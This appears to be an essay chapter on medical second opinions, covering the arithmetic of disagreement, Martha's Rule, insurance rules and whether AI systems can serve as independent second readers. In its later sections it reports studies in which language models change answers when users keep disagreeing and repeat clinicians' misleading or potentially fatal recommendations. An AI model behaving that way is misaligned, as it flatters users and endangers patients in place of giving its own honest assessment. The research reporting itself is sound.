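Suppose a scan either shows cancer or doesn't, and two radiologists read it independently. Each is right 90% of the time. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

(0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.18

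So the first and second opinions disagree in 18% of cases. Because the two are equally good, the second is right in only half of those cases. A patient who always switches to the second diagnosis is therefore no better off on average than one who never asked for a second opinion.

Suppose the first radiologist is right 90% of the time and the second is right 95% of the time. The second corrects the first in 9.5% of cases (0.1 × 0.95) and wrongly contradicts the first in 4.5% (0.9 × 0.05). They disagree in 14% of cases, and the second is right in about 68% of those (9.5 ÷ 14).

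| First reader right | Second reader right | Disagreements per 1,000 cases | Second reader right in | Second reader wrong in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 95% | 140 | 95 | 45 |
| 90% | 85% | 220 | 85 | 135 |
| 70% | 70% | 420 | 210 | 210 |

The better second reader disagrees with the first less often. With a second reader who is right only 85% of the time, the number of changed diagnoses rises from 140 to 220 per 1,000, but most of the changes are mistakes. If a second-opinion service advertises how many diagnoses it changes, many of those changes could therefore be errors. In the last row, which covers hard cases where both readers do badly, disagreement is more than double that in the first row, and the second reader is still right only half the time.

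Ruth learns more when the two radiologists agree. In the first row they agree in 820 cases out of 1,000, and both are right in 810 of those, or nearly 99%, compared with 90% for a single reader. A second opinion that confirms the first is therefore quite valuable, even though it would count as no change in every study above. The calculation assumes that the two readers make mistakes independently, and shared errors would make their agreement less reassuring.

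Real diagnoses can have more than two possible answers. If a cough has ten possible causes, two doctors can disagree and both be wrong.

### Which studies checked who was right

To find out which doctor was right, researchers need stronger evidence than a third opinion, such as tissue from an operation or a year of follow-up. Few of these studies had it. Van Such and colleagues measured the referral diagnosis against Mayo's final diagnosis, and the mouth and jaw study treated the specialists' diagnosis as correct. Both choices are defensible because the second doctors had more expertise or more information, but they mean that a second doctor's mistake is counted as a correction. Jahanzeb notes that cancer researchers have also done little to track patients' long-term outcomes.

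Zan and colleagues checked which reading was right in cases where the two differed and doctors later established a definitive diagnosis. The second reader was right 84% of the time. If those cases were typical, specialists re-reading 1,000 scans would correct about 65 reports and wrongly contradict about 12, which would be worthwhile. But the cases may not have been typical, because doctors usually establish a definitive diagnosis through surgery or a biopsy, which they are more likely to perform when a reader has seen something worrying. If the second reader wrongly reassured a patient, that patient might never have had the test that would have revealed the mistake.

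In the breast-imaging study in Jahanzeb's review, patients sought a second reading after a scan but before anyone had diagnosed cancer. The first reader had missed 35% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed after the second reading. This is strong evidence that second readers catch cancers that first readers miss. To know whether the women were better off overall, one would also need to count those who had a needle biopsy only because of a second reader's false alarm.

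Other researchers have compared the advice with treatment guidelines, a standard independent of both doctors. In a German study of 164 patients with breast or gynaecological cancer, 34.8% of the first recommendations didn't follow the guidelines, and the researchers judged that the second opinion improved care in 56.7% of cases. This comparison shows whether a patient was missing out on standard treatment, but not whether the diagnosis was right.

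Second opinions can also favour one treatment. Jahanzeb's review also includes an American survey of 238 men with prostate cancer and their urologists, the specialists who perform prostate surgery. The share of recommendations for surgery rose from 71% at the first opinion to 91% at the second. The increase included men with low-risk disease, for whom guidelines now usually favour monitoring. A patient who leans towards waiting, as Ruth does, may learn more from a radiologist or a lung physician than from another surgeon.

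### Martha's Rule

Most second opinions take days or weeks to arrange, which is too slow for a patient who is getting worse by the hour. English hospitals now have a faster route that patients and families can use without a doctor's permission.

Martha Mills was 13 when she injured her pancreas falling off her bike in 2021. She developed sepsis in hospital, and staff didn't act on her family's concerns that she was getting worse. A coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Under Martha's Rule, which the National Health Service (NHS) began testing in April 2024, staff must ask patients at least daily how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Any member of staff who is worried about a patient and isn't getting a response can call in a different team, usually one that specialises in critical care. Patients, relatives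 and carers can call that team too, on a number that the hospital advertises on its wards. The team should be available day and night.

NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) counts 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 4,336 (32%) were about acute deterioration, meaning that the patient was rapidly getting sicker. These calls ended as follows:

| Result of the review | Calls | Share of deterioration calls |
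|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care, a specialist or another higher level of care | 574 | 13% |
| Other change in treatment, such as tests, antibiotics or oxygen | 1,930 | 45% |
| Advice recorded, no change in care | 1,832 | 42% |

So about 19% of all calls led to a transfer or a change of treatment for a deteriorating patient. Most of the 9,145 calls that weren't about acute deterioration concerned poor communication or non-emergency clinical problems, such as a delayed test or a medication mix-up. Families and carers made 72% of all calls. Acute deterioration was the subject of 29% of their calls, compared with 60% of calls from staff, as one would expect from people without medical training, but families still made 2,814 of the 4,336 deterioration calls. Use has kept growing, and Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports more than 19,000 calls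 by the end of July 2026, with a record 1,678 in that month.

Early warning scores are a simple kind of algorithm. Hospitals calculate them from measurements such as heart rate and temperature, and a high enough score brings a doctor to the bedside. Between June 2025 and March 2026, staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about acute deterioration. In 1,816 of these (81%), the score wasn't high enough to trigger a review, yet 1,248 of those 1,816 calls led to a transfer or another change in treatment. Relatives may notice changes that a thermometer doesn't measure, such as a patient no longer making sense.

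These figures support keeping a route to human help open when the software detects nothing wrong. They don't show that relatives are better than the scores at spotting danger, because they include only patients for whom somebody made a call, which leaves out everyone whose score brought a doctor in time. NHS England warns that it didn't collect the figures to compare relatives with the scores.

The larger gap is the lack of a comparison group. NHS England's *Over 10,000 calls to Martha’s Rule in first 16 months* (2026) credits the scheme with "saving lives", which may well be true, but nobody knows how many of the 574 transfers would have happened soon afterwards without the scheme, or how many of the 1,930 other changes helped. Finding out would require a comparison with similar patients in hospitals without the scheme, or at least a careful comparison of death rates before and after it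 began.

Researchers are now attempting the second kind of study. It is not yet known whether the scheme reduces deterioration across all patient groups, according to NIHR's *National Martha’s Rule Summative Evaluation*, a three-year project by England's public funder of health research. The team will track deaths and intensive care admissions over time at the 221 hospital sites and look at whether people with language barriers or cognitive impairment can use the scheme.

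The NHS is expanding the scheme before the results are in. Its standard contract requires every trust (the public bodies that run its hospitals) to have the scheme in place by 31 March 2027, according to NHS England's *Martha’s Rule* (2026). Emergency departments must follow by March 2028, after a pilot at seven trusts that drew 69 calls. HSJ's *‘Landmark’ safety policy was barely tested before launch* reports that the version for maternity units had been used 13 times in its pilot when ministers adopted it. Expanding early is easier to justify here than for a drug, since a call costs little and the main risk is taking a critical care team away from someone sicker. The emergency department pilot needed no additional clinical staff, but 69 calls are too few to be a good test of staffing needs.

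Martha's Rule wouldn't help Ruth, who is at home and not deteriorating. It provides an urgent review of whether a patient needs more care now, and the visiting team may leave the original diagnosis alone. Still, she would benefit from many of the features that make it usable. It is free and requires no referral, the reviewer comes from a different team, and the phone number is posted on the wall.

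### Who gets a second opinion and who pays

Ordinary second opinions are much harder to get, and the patients who get them aren't a random sample. In the surveys Jahanzeb collected, 6.5% to 42% of people with cancer had sought one. Those who had tended to be younger, better educated, wealthier, insured and female. In one study, having health insurance doubled the odds. Some American studies found that Black patients sought second opinions less often than white patients, while others found no difference.

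The percentages above mostly come from people with the time and money to seek a second opinion, so they may not hold for other patients. Patients who are poor or don't speak the doctor's language are the least likely to send a scan to someone else. If an AI system works less well for them, its errors could therefore last longer.

In the United States, coverage for second opinions depends on the plan. Medicare, the public insurance for people over 65, covers most of the cost of a second opinion before non-emergency surgery and helps pay for a third if the first two disagree. Private insurers set their own rules and may pay only for doctors in their network, who may work alongside the first doctor. Some employers buy access to a service like the one Meyer and colleagues studied. James Naessens, a health services researcher at Mayo Clinic, has argued that insurers should cover more second-opinion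 appointments, especially when a primary care provider makes the referral.

English patients can ask for a second opinion free of charge, and the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, tells them to respect a patient's right to seek one. But the NHS has no legal duty to arrange one every time, and the patient may have to join another queue.

Germany has gone further. Since 2015, people with statutory health insurance, about nine in ten residents, have had a legal right to an independent second opinion before certain planned operations. A national committee of doctors, hospitals and insurers selects operations that surgeons may be performing too often because they pay well. The list started with tonsil removal and hysterectomy and now includes knee and hip replacement and several kinds of spinal surgery.

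The German rules deal with two obstacles that patients face elsewhere. The doctor who recommends the operation must tell the patient about the right, normally at least ten days before the planned date, so the patient doesn't need to know the law. The second opinion, paid for by the insurer, can't come from the doctor or hospital that would carry out the operation, which removes the most obvious financial conflict.

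There is some evidence that patients want second opinions. Weyerstraß, Prediger and colleagues (2020), in *Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany*, studied patients who used one programme between 2011 and 2016 and found that the second treatment recommendation often differed from the first. Insurers can also offer more than the law requires. *Improving the Quality of Care for Cancer Patients through Oncological Second Opinions* describes a hotline through which members of AOK, a group of statutory insurers, could ask a panel of cancer specialists at a university centre to review their case.

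Even in Germany, Ruth would have no statutory right to a second opinion. The entitlement depends on which operation a doctor proposes, and a needle biopsy of the lung isn't on the list. It makes no difference that software produced the diagnosis. A second reading of her scan would cost less than most of what the German law covers, because the images already exist, nobody has to examine her, and a radiologist could re-read the scan in well under an hour. An insurer could reasonably pay for one such reading whenever software has rated a finding as probable cancer and the next step is a biopsy or surgery.

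## Whether another AI system can give the second opinion

In many places Ruth would have to wait for a second radiologist or pay for one. Another AI system could re-read her scan within minutes for very little money. Whether it would protect her depends on how often it is right about the cases the first system gets wrong.

### The argument for a right to a second opinion

Ploug and Holm, who also defended the right to refuse AI, argue that patients should have a right to a second opinion on an AI diagnosis. The argument has five premises:

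1. People have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm.
2. AI will inevitably harm some people through inaccurate and biased decisions.
3. Informed consent and the right to refuse AI protect people less effectively than a second opinion would.
4. A second opinion is an effective protection against some of this harm.
5. There are no compelling reasons against introducing the right.

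They have a positive right in mind, so the health service would have to arrange the second opinion, not merely permit it. They concede that a right to protect yourself doesn't automatically give somebody else a duty to help. But they reply that informed consent has the same problem and still protects patients' more basic rights well enough.

They think refusal protects patients less well than a second opinion, because a patient who refuses AI avoids its mistakes without correcting them and loses whatever accuracy it would have added. She gives up more as AI improves, so they expect fewer people to refuse. A patient who asks for a second opinion can check the AI's result and still benefit from its accuracy.

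This argument is persuasive for a patient who mainly wants the right diagnosis. But a second opinion corrects only her diagnosis, and the software will make the same mistake with the next patient unless somebody reports it. A second opinion also can't replace refusal for someone who objects to the AI or to the biopsy itself.

The second premise is true of doctors as well, so Ploug and Holm have to explain why the right should be specific to AI. They argue that a doctor can give reasons suited to the patient and can reconsider when the patient objects. A locked model, one that no longer changes, gives the same output whenever it receives the same data, so asking it again is pointless. Doctors who work with AI may also defer to it or lose their skills, which makes them less likely to catch its errors.

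These are good reasons for giving Ruth a second opinion, but weaker ones for denying it to a patient whose doctor worked alone and may be just as wrong. A right based on the stakes of the decision, like Germany's right to a second opinion for certain operations, would cover both patients.

Ploug and Holm think a second opinion could come from a doctor or from another AI system, provided that system is "wholly independent" of the first, with a substantially different model or algorithm. A doctor could explain the opinion better, and patients might trust it more, but doctors are expensive, and those who haven't come to rely on AI may become hard to find. Ploug and Holm expected competition between many products to make AI opinions affordable. They lean towards letting patients choose between a doctor and an AI system, although they accept that the evidence may eventually favour offering only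 an AI opinion.

The argument doesn't specify what would make two AI systems independent, and its fourth premise depends on the answer. The fifth premise also needs more support. Cheap second opinions will produce many disagreements, and someone will have to settle each one.

### Calling in a doctor when the AI disagrees

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a *rule of disagreement* for second opinions from AI. The doctor makes a diagnosis, and then the AI makes its own. If the two disagree, another physician must give a second opinion; otherwise, nobody needs to do anything more. Kempt and Nagel would apply the rule whether the patient, the doctor or a hospital policy had prompted the check.

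They argue that two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or both see that they need another test. In their view, a doctor can't do this with an AI system. Some tools show which features influenced the system's output, but the doctor has to interpret those features and will bring her own assumptions to the task. She must then either adopt a diagnosis she can't justify or reject one from a system that may be more accurate than she is.

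Kempt and Nagel compare a second opinion from an AI system to one from a colleague with an excellent record who gives a different diagnosis and dies before explaining it. They argue that the first doctor shouldn't just adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because nobody could then take responsibility for it. Another living physician can give reasons and take responsibility for them.

This part of the argument is dated, because current language models can explain a diagnosis at length and respond to objections. But the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Mishra and colleagues also found that models often change their answers when a user keeps disagreeing, so a doctor who talks an AI system out of its diagnosis hasn't necessarily shown that the diagnosis was wrong.

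Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that doctors may break the rule by consulting the AI first. They also accept that the rule makes no sense where there are no doctors, and that the need for some care there outweighs their worry about responsibility.

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement between a doctor and an AI system needs justifying too. The two can reach the same answer for different reasons, or by coincidence, so a doctor who takes agreement as confirmation may be mistaken. If agreement needs as much justification as disagreement, they argue, another physician would have to look at every case, and the AI would save no time.

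In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) add that consulting another physician may not settle a disagreement between a doctor and an AI system. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor would rather monitor the patient. Finding another physician takes time that the patient may not have, and that physician might suggest yet another treatment. The doctor might do better to take the AI's advice as a reason to reconsider, and perhaps choose a shorter course of blood thinners.

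That objection is strongest for urgent choices between treatments, where compromise is possible. A nodule either is cancer or isn't, and Ruth has weeks to find another radiologist.

Jongsma and Sand's objection is more serious, but I don't think it requires another doctor in every case. If a hospital knew how often its doctors and its AI agreed on a wrong diagnosis, it would know how much to trust their agreement, which matters because under the rule of disagreement nobody calls for help when the doctor and the AI agree.

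### Why two systems can make the same mistakes

A second reader can be independent in two ways. One is not having seen the first reader's answer, which a hospital can arrange by withholding it. The other is statistical independence, meaning a mistake by the first reader doesn't make a mistake by the second more likely. Two radiologists who are each right 90% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, would both be wrong in only 1% of cases if their errors were independent. Two readers who have never communicated can still be wrong together much more often than that.

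*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which different people independently wrote 27 versions of a program. In a million tests of each version, the programs failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others and cause even programs that share no code to fail.

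Medical AI systems can have more in common than those programs did. If two companies train nodule software on scans in which radiologists often mislabelled old scars as tumours, both products will learn to make the same mistake. Language models learn from much of the same text, including the same outdated advice. Two products with different names may even run on the same underlying model.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13%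 expected by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their makers and designs differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. A patient or hospital therefore can't tell from brand names whether two systems are independent.

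Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, since people would also be drawn to the more tempting wrong answers. The study also covered general knowledge, not patients. But it shows a danger in comparing two AI opinions, since two wrong answers will often match and look like confirmation. The same problem arises when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge tended to overrate less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

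Adding more systems doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority sometimes chose a different one.

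### Whether doctors and AI make different mistakes

Doctors may be better than a second AI system at catching an AI system's errors, because they learn and reason differently from AI systems. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested this on 2,133 written cases from an online platform for medical professionals. Doctors had supplied 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses, and five language models each listed up to five diagnoses per case.

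The models agreed with one another more than they agreed with physicians, and the difference was especially large when both answers were wrong. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician included it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. When a physician left it off, a model included it in 31% to 51% of cases.

Those figures also show that doctors' errors are not independent of models' errors, though the overlap is smaller than between two models. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but did noticeably worse on the cases a model had got wrong.

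Adding one physician's list of diagnoses improved every model's results, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average physician. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. These results suggest that a patient whose doctor made the diagnosis alone may gain more from a good AI system than from a second doctor, while a patient whose diagnosis came from AI should look for a doctor who hasn't relied on it.

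The models were from the GPT-4 generation, and today's are much more accurate. None of the cases included images. The platform's editors may also have favoured cases with teaching value, which probably explains why physicians missed so many. The figures are therefore better evidence of the pattern of errors than of how often a doctor or a current model would be wrong in a clinic.

### Cases that every system missed

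*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, September 2026) tested newer models in simulated consultations. It compared eight physicians with four general-purpose models and Doctorina, a medical AI product for patients. The study used 150 invented primary care cases in Polish, with another AI model playing the patient.

Doctorina's maker, the Cypriot company A.I. Doctor Medical Assist, ran the study, and six of the nine authors have ties to the product. Doctorina's main diagnosis matched the reference answer in 82% of cases, compared with 57% for the physicians. Each physician worked through 30 cases in one session of about six hours without reference materials, and the reviewers could see whose answers they were marking. Both are reasons to distrust the size of that gap. The company had less reason to exaggerate how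 often its product and its competitors failed together.

All five AI systems missed the reference diagnosis in eight of the 150 cases. Multiplying their error rates suggests that, if their errors were independent, all five would miss the diagnosis in about one in 1,000 cases. In seven of the eight cases, every physician who saw the case also missed the diagnosis, although only one or two physicians saw each case.

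Some of those misses may have been reasonable answers. The study counted a diagnosis as a miss if it wasn't the one the case writers had designated, even if it was on their list of acceptable alternatives. Nkansah and colleagues suggest that ambiguous reference answers, unusual symptoms, questions that nobody asked and a common failure of reasoning could explain the misses.

The study also gives enough detail to work out what would happen if a patient checked Doctorina's answer with one of the two best general-purpose models:

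| | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in all 150 cases | 21% | 26% |
| Wrong in the 27 cases Doctorina got wrong | 56% | 59% |
| Cases where it was right and Doctorina wrong | 12 | 11 |
| Cases where it was wrong and Doctorina right | 17 | 23 |

Kimi was wrong more than twice as often on the cases Doctorina got wrong as it was across all cases. It still answered 12 of those 27 cases correctly, so a second AI opinion has some value. But a patient who always switched to Kimi's answer would have avoided 12 mistakes and received 17 new ones. Disagreement between the two would have been useful mainly as a reason to see a doctor.

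Agreement between Doctorina and Kimi would have been less reassuring than it looked. Both were right in 106 cases and both were wrong in 15. If they gave the same wrong answer in all 15, a diagnosis they agreed on was right 88% of the time, compared with 82% for Doctorina alone. If their errors had been independent, agreed diagnoses would have been right about 94% of the time. If some of the 15 pairs of wrong answers differed, the true figure is somewhat higher than 88%, because the patient would have seen a disagreement in those cases.

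Doctorina also illustrates how hard it is for a patient to choose an independent second system. The version in the study ran on OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-5. A patient who checked its advice with ChatGPT would have been using products from two different companies, but both ran on OpenAI models.

### Auditing shared errors

Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure shared errors on its own cases before it relies on a language model as a check. In their *paired-error audit*, a clinician records a diagnosis and plan before seeing the model's answer. The hospital runs a locked version of the model on the same information and marks both answers against a reference standard chosen beforehand. Each case falls into one of four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, or both wrong.

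An overall accuracy score doesn't show how often a model is right when the hospital's doctors are wrong. Two models can each be 90% accurate even though one also gets those cases wrong and the other gets most of them right.

Their example uses invented figures for 1,000 cases. The clinician alone is wrong in 8.0%, the model alone in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. In total, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in:

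0.095 × 0.075 = 0.0071, or 0.71%

The observed 1.5% is 2.1 times that.

| Result | Cases in the example | Cases if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 845 | 837 |
| Only the clinician wrong | 80 | 88 |
| Only the model wrong | 60 | 68 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 7 |

For a patient, the model's error rate in cases where the first diagnosis was wrong is more useful than its overall error rate. The clinician was wrong in 95 cases, and the model was also wrong in 15 of them. So if her first diagnosis was wrong, her chance of getting a second wrong answer is 15 ÷ 95, or about 16%. The model's overall error rate of 7.5% would understate that risk.

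Ruth's situation is the reverse, because software read her scan first. In the example, the model was wrong in 75 cases, and the clinician was also wrong in 15 of those. So if the first reading is a mistake, a clinician working without the software will repeat it 20% of the time, although clinicians are wrong in only 9.5% of all cases.

In the same example, the rule of disagreement would send a second physician the 140 cases in which only one reader was wrong. Amoei and colleagues likewise send disagreements to an independent second clinician. The other 860 cases would go through without further review, and at most 15 of them would be wrong, compared with 95 of all 1,000 before the AI check. If the second physician usually settles the disagreement correctly, this is a large improvement, and it needs far fewer doctors than Jongsma and Sand feared. But the patients whom both readers got wrong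 would have been falsely reassured twice, and they may be less likely than before to seek another opinion.

### How many cases an audit needs

Shared errors are rare, so an audit needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues start with about 1,000, because a serious harm that occurs in 1% of cases should then appear about ten times. They call this a floor, since ten events are enough to notice a problem but too few to measure it precisely.

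Approving a pair of readers takes far more evidence. Under one suggested rule, a hospital might reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number that independence predicts. In the example, that limit is about 8.5 errors per 1,000 cases. An independent pair would produce about seven, which is so close to the limit that chance can easily hide the difference. To be reasonably sure after 1,000 cases that a pair's true rate is under the limit, the hospital would have to find no more than about two shared errors.

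As a result, even a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. A smaller audit is better at exposing a bad pair than at confirming a good one. The 15 shared errors in the example give a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 2.5%, which lies just above the limit.

Few hospitals could establish the correct diagnosis in 20,000 cases, especially since many patients never have the biopsy that would settle it. Several hospitals could pool their cases to get a precise estimate, and each could run a smaller audit to check for an obvious local problem. Every important update to the model would require another audit.

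A limit of 1.2 times may also be the wrong test for patients. The model in the example fails it, yet catches 80 of the clinician's 95 mistakes. Rejecting the model would make sense if the hospital had a better second reader, but two doctors trained in the same way also share errors. An audit should therefore have a second clinician read some of the same cases. If the second clinician catches only 70 of those 95 mistakes, rejecting the model and using that clinician instead would expose patients to 10 more uncaught mistakes.

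Amoei and colleagues know of no published audit of this kind from a hospital that was about to deploy a model. Until such audits exist, a hospital that calls a second AI reading independent can usually mean only that the second system didn't see the first system's answer.

### Asking a public chatbot

Many patients won't wait for a hospital to offer a second opinion. Ruth could paste her scan report into a chatbot tonight and ask whether the nodule is really likely to be cancer.

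The best evidence on how well the public uses chatbots for medical decisions comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial published in February 2026. In the trial, 1,298 adults in the UK read medical scenarios and said what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would.

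On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure. The models had most of the medical knowledge that participants needed, but participants often didn't get it from the conversation, partly because they left out important details.

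All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for what a patient has left out. The models in Nkansah and colleagues' study had to ask questions and did well. But an AI played the patient, with instructions to answer truthfully and briefly, whereas a frightened person may not mention a symptom, such as weight loss, that would change the diagnosis.

Medical training seems to help people use a model well. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 trial with 68 students, those with access to a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. Unlike medical students, patients asking about their own illness often don't know which symptoms to report and can't recognise a good answer on a list.

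Switching chatbots doesn't remove the risk of bad advice. In *Safety, accuracy, empathic communication, information quality, and readability*, three urologists judged five chatbots' answers to 58 questions about a painful bladder condition, without knowing which chatbot had written them. Every chatbot gave some unsafe answers. The rate ranged from 5.2% for ChatGPT to 8.6% for DeepSeek and Doubao, a difference that chance could explain. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, describes a comparison of six chatbots on chronic cough. Their answers were about 80% accurate on average, but each left out important clinical information.

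None of these studies tested what Ruth would be doing, which is asking a chatbot whether a diagnosis is right. The nearest evidence comes from *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026), which tested 15 models on pairs of clinical notes, one correct and one with an error inserted. The models could find the relevant evidence but couldn't reliably judge whether it showed a mistake. The same model might tend to report errors in one language and overlook them in another. So if a chatbot tells Ruth that her report looks sound, or that something is wrong with it, the answer may reflect the model's general tendency to respond that way.

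A chatbot can still help her prepare for a better second opinion. She could describe the nodule's size and appearance, her age and her smoking history, but leave out the words "probable cancer", which might steer the answer. She could then ask what else the nodule could be and which test would tell the possibilities apart. If the chatbot suggests an old scar, she can ask a radiologist whether any earlier scan shows the same spot. A nodule that has looked the same for years is much less likely to be cancer, and a chatbot that has only her new report can't make that comparison.

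## Keeping a reviewer from being steered by the first answer

Reading the words "probable cancer" can steer a radiologist as well as a chatbot. A doctor who sees the AI's rating first may read the scan to fit it, and an AI system that sees a doctor's diagnosis may repeat it as its own. In either case, Ruth would have two matching answers based on a single assessment of her scan.

### When a doctor sees the AI's answer

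In a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three patients.

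In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who received error-free AI advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice included errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The advice was wrong in only half of the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably larger than the average suggests. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of the physicians consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

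Zwaan and colleagues objected that any wrong information would have the same effect. A doctor who relies on a mistaken laboratory report will also do worse, and nobody would call that automation bias. The objection is fair, because the trial had no group that received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook, so it can't show that doctors trust AI more than other sources. It also had no group working without advice, so the 14-point gap compares good advice with bad and doesn't measure how much worse doctors do with bad advice than with none.

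Doctors follow other doctors' mistakes. Joann Elmore and colleagues had 149 pathologists diagnose skin biopsies from 90 patients. More than a year later, they sent out the same images with another specialist's diagnosis attached (Healio, 2022). The pathologists moved towards that diagnosis, sometimes away from a correct one. According to Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022), this happened even to those who had said that earlier diagnoses didn't influence them at all. Zwaan and colleagues are probably right that the problem isn't peculiar to AI. The same remedy applies whether the first answer came from a doctor or an AI.

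The effect can be much larger with images. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a finding looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting each grade, but the suggestions were simulated. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

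| Radiologist's experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures show that experience is only partial protection. They don't predict how often a real product would mislead its users, because few hospitals would keep one that was wrong 12 times in 40. Very experienced readers did better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where false alarms on brain scans didn't change how often they called a scan normal. Among inexperienced readers, the share of those scans called normal fell from 63% to 23%. That study had only nine readers.

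A doctor can also read the image correctly and still follow the AI on what to do about it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, when trainee radiologists saw a wrong estimate of cancer risk but graded the case correctly, they still chose the treatment plan that fitted the wrong estimate 19.4% of the time. Ruth's doctor could think the nodule looks like an old scar and recommend the biopsy anyway.

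Researchers have tried several ways of making doctors more careful with the AI's answer. One is to explain the answer, but *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations didn't remove the harm from biased advice. Another is to withhold the answer when the AI's confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this helped overall but increased the number of missed diagnoses. In a 2026 trial with 72 physicians, Qazi's group tested nudges, which are small prompts or changes in presentation that encourage people to check. With a nudge, the doctor still sees the AI's answer while she forms her opinion. Hiding the answer until she has formed her own opinion prevents it from influencing her first judgement.

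### When an AI system sees the doctor's answer

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested the opposite direction, in which a clinician's input influences the AI. They used 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 variants of eight language models. Each model diagnosed every case without clinician input, with an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and with a misleading version of that list. The misleading version left out the correct diagnosis and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest. The researchers instructed the models to analyse each case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

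The expert's list raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and the misleading list lowered it by 5.4 points. Part of the gain came from models repeating the expert's list, which contained the correct diagnosis. Lopez and colleagues couldn't separate this copying from better reasoning.

These averages seem to favour showing the model what the doctor thinks. The gain would outweigh the loss as long as the doctor's list contained the correct diagnosis in more than about 21% of cases:

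5.4 ÷ (20.4 + 5.4) = 0.21

For a second opinion, though, this is the wrong calculation. A model that repeats a doctor's correct diagnosis adds only confidence. A patient needs the model most when her doctor has missed the diagnosis, and in those cases the doctor's list made the models perform worse.

GPT-4o lost 29.8 points with the misleading list, while two variants of Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. The models also repeated next steps that clinicians judged could kill the patient. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these steps at least once in 20 attempts. On their highest reasoning settings, GPT-5 repeated 26% and Gemini 3 Pro 11%. Newer models may do better, but a hospital would have to test the version it plans to use.

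Lopez and colleagues also tested some remedies. On three models, they added a sentence in which the clinician admitted to not being confident. This recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading list and kept the benefit of the expert's list. But a doctor who is confidently wrong won't write that sentence, so the software would have to add it for everyone. Another remedy was to keep only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of a model's 20 attempts. This cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3% on average, but also discarded about a fifth of the helpful steps.

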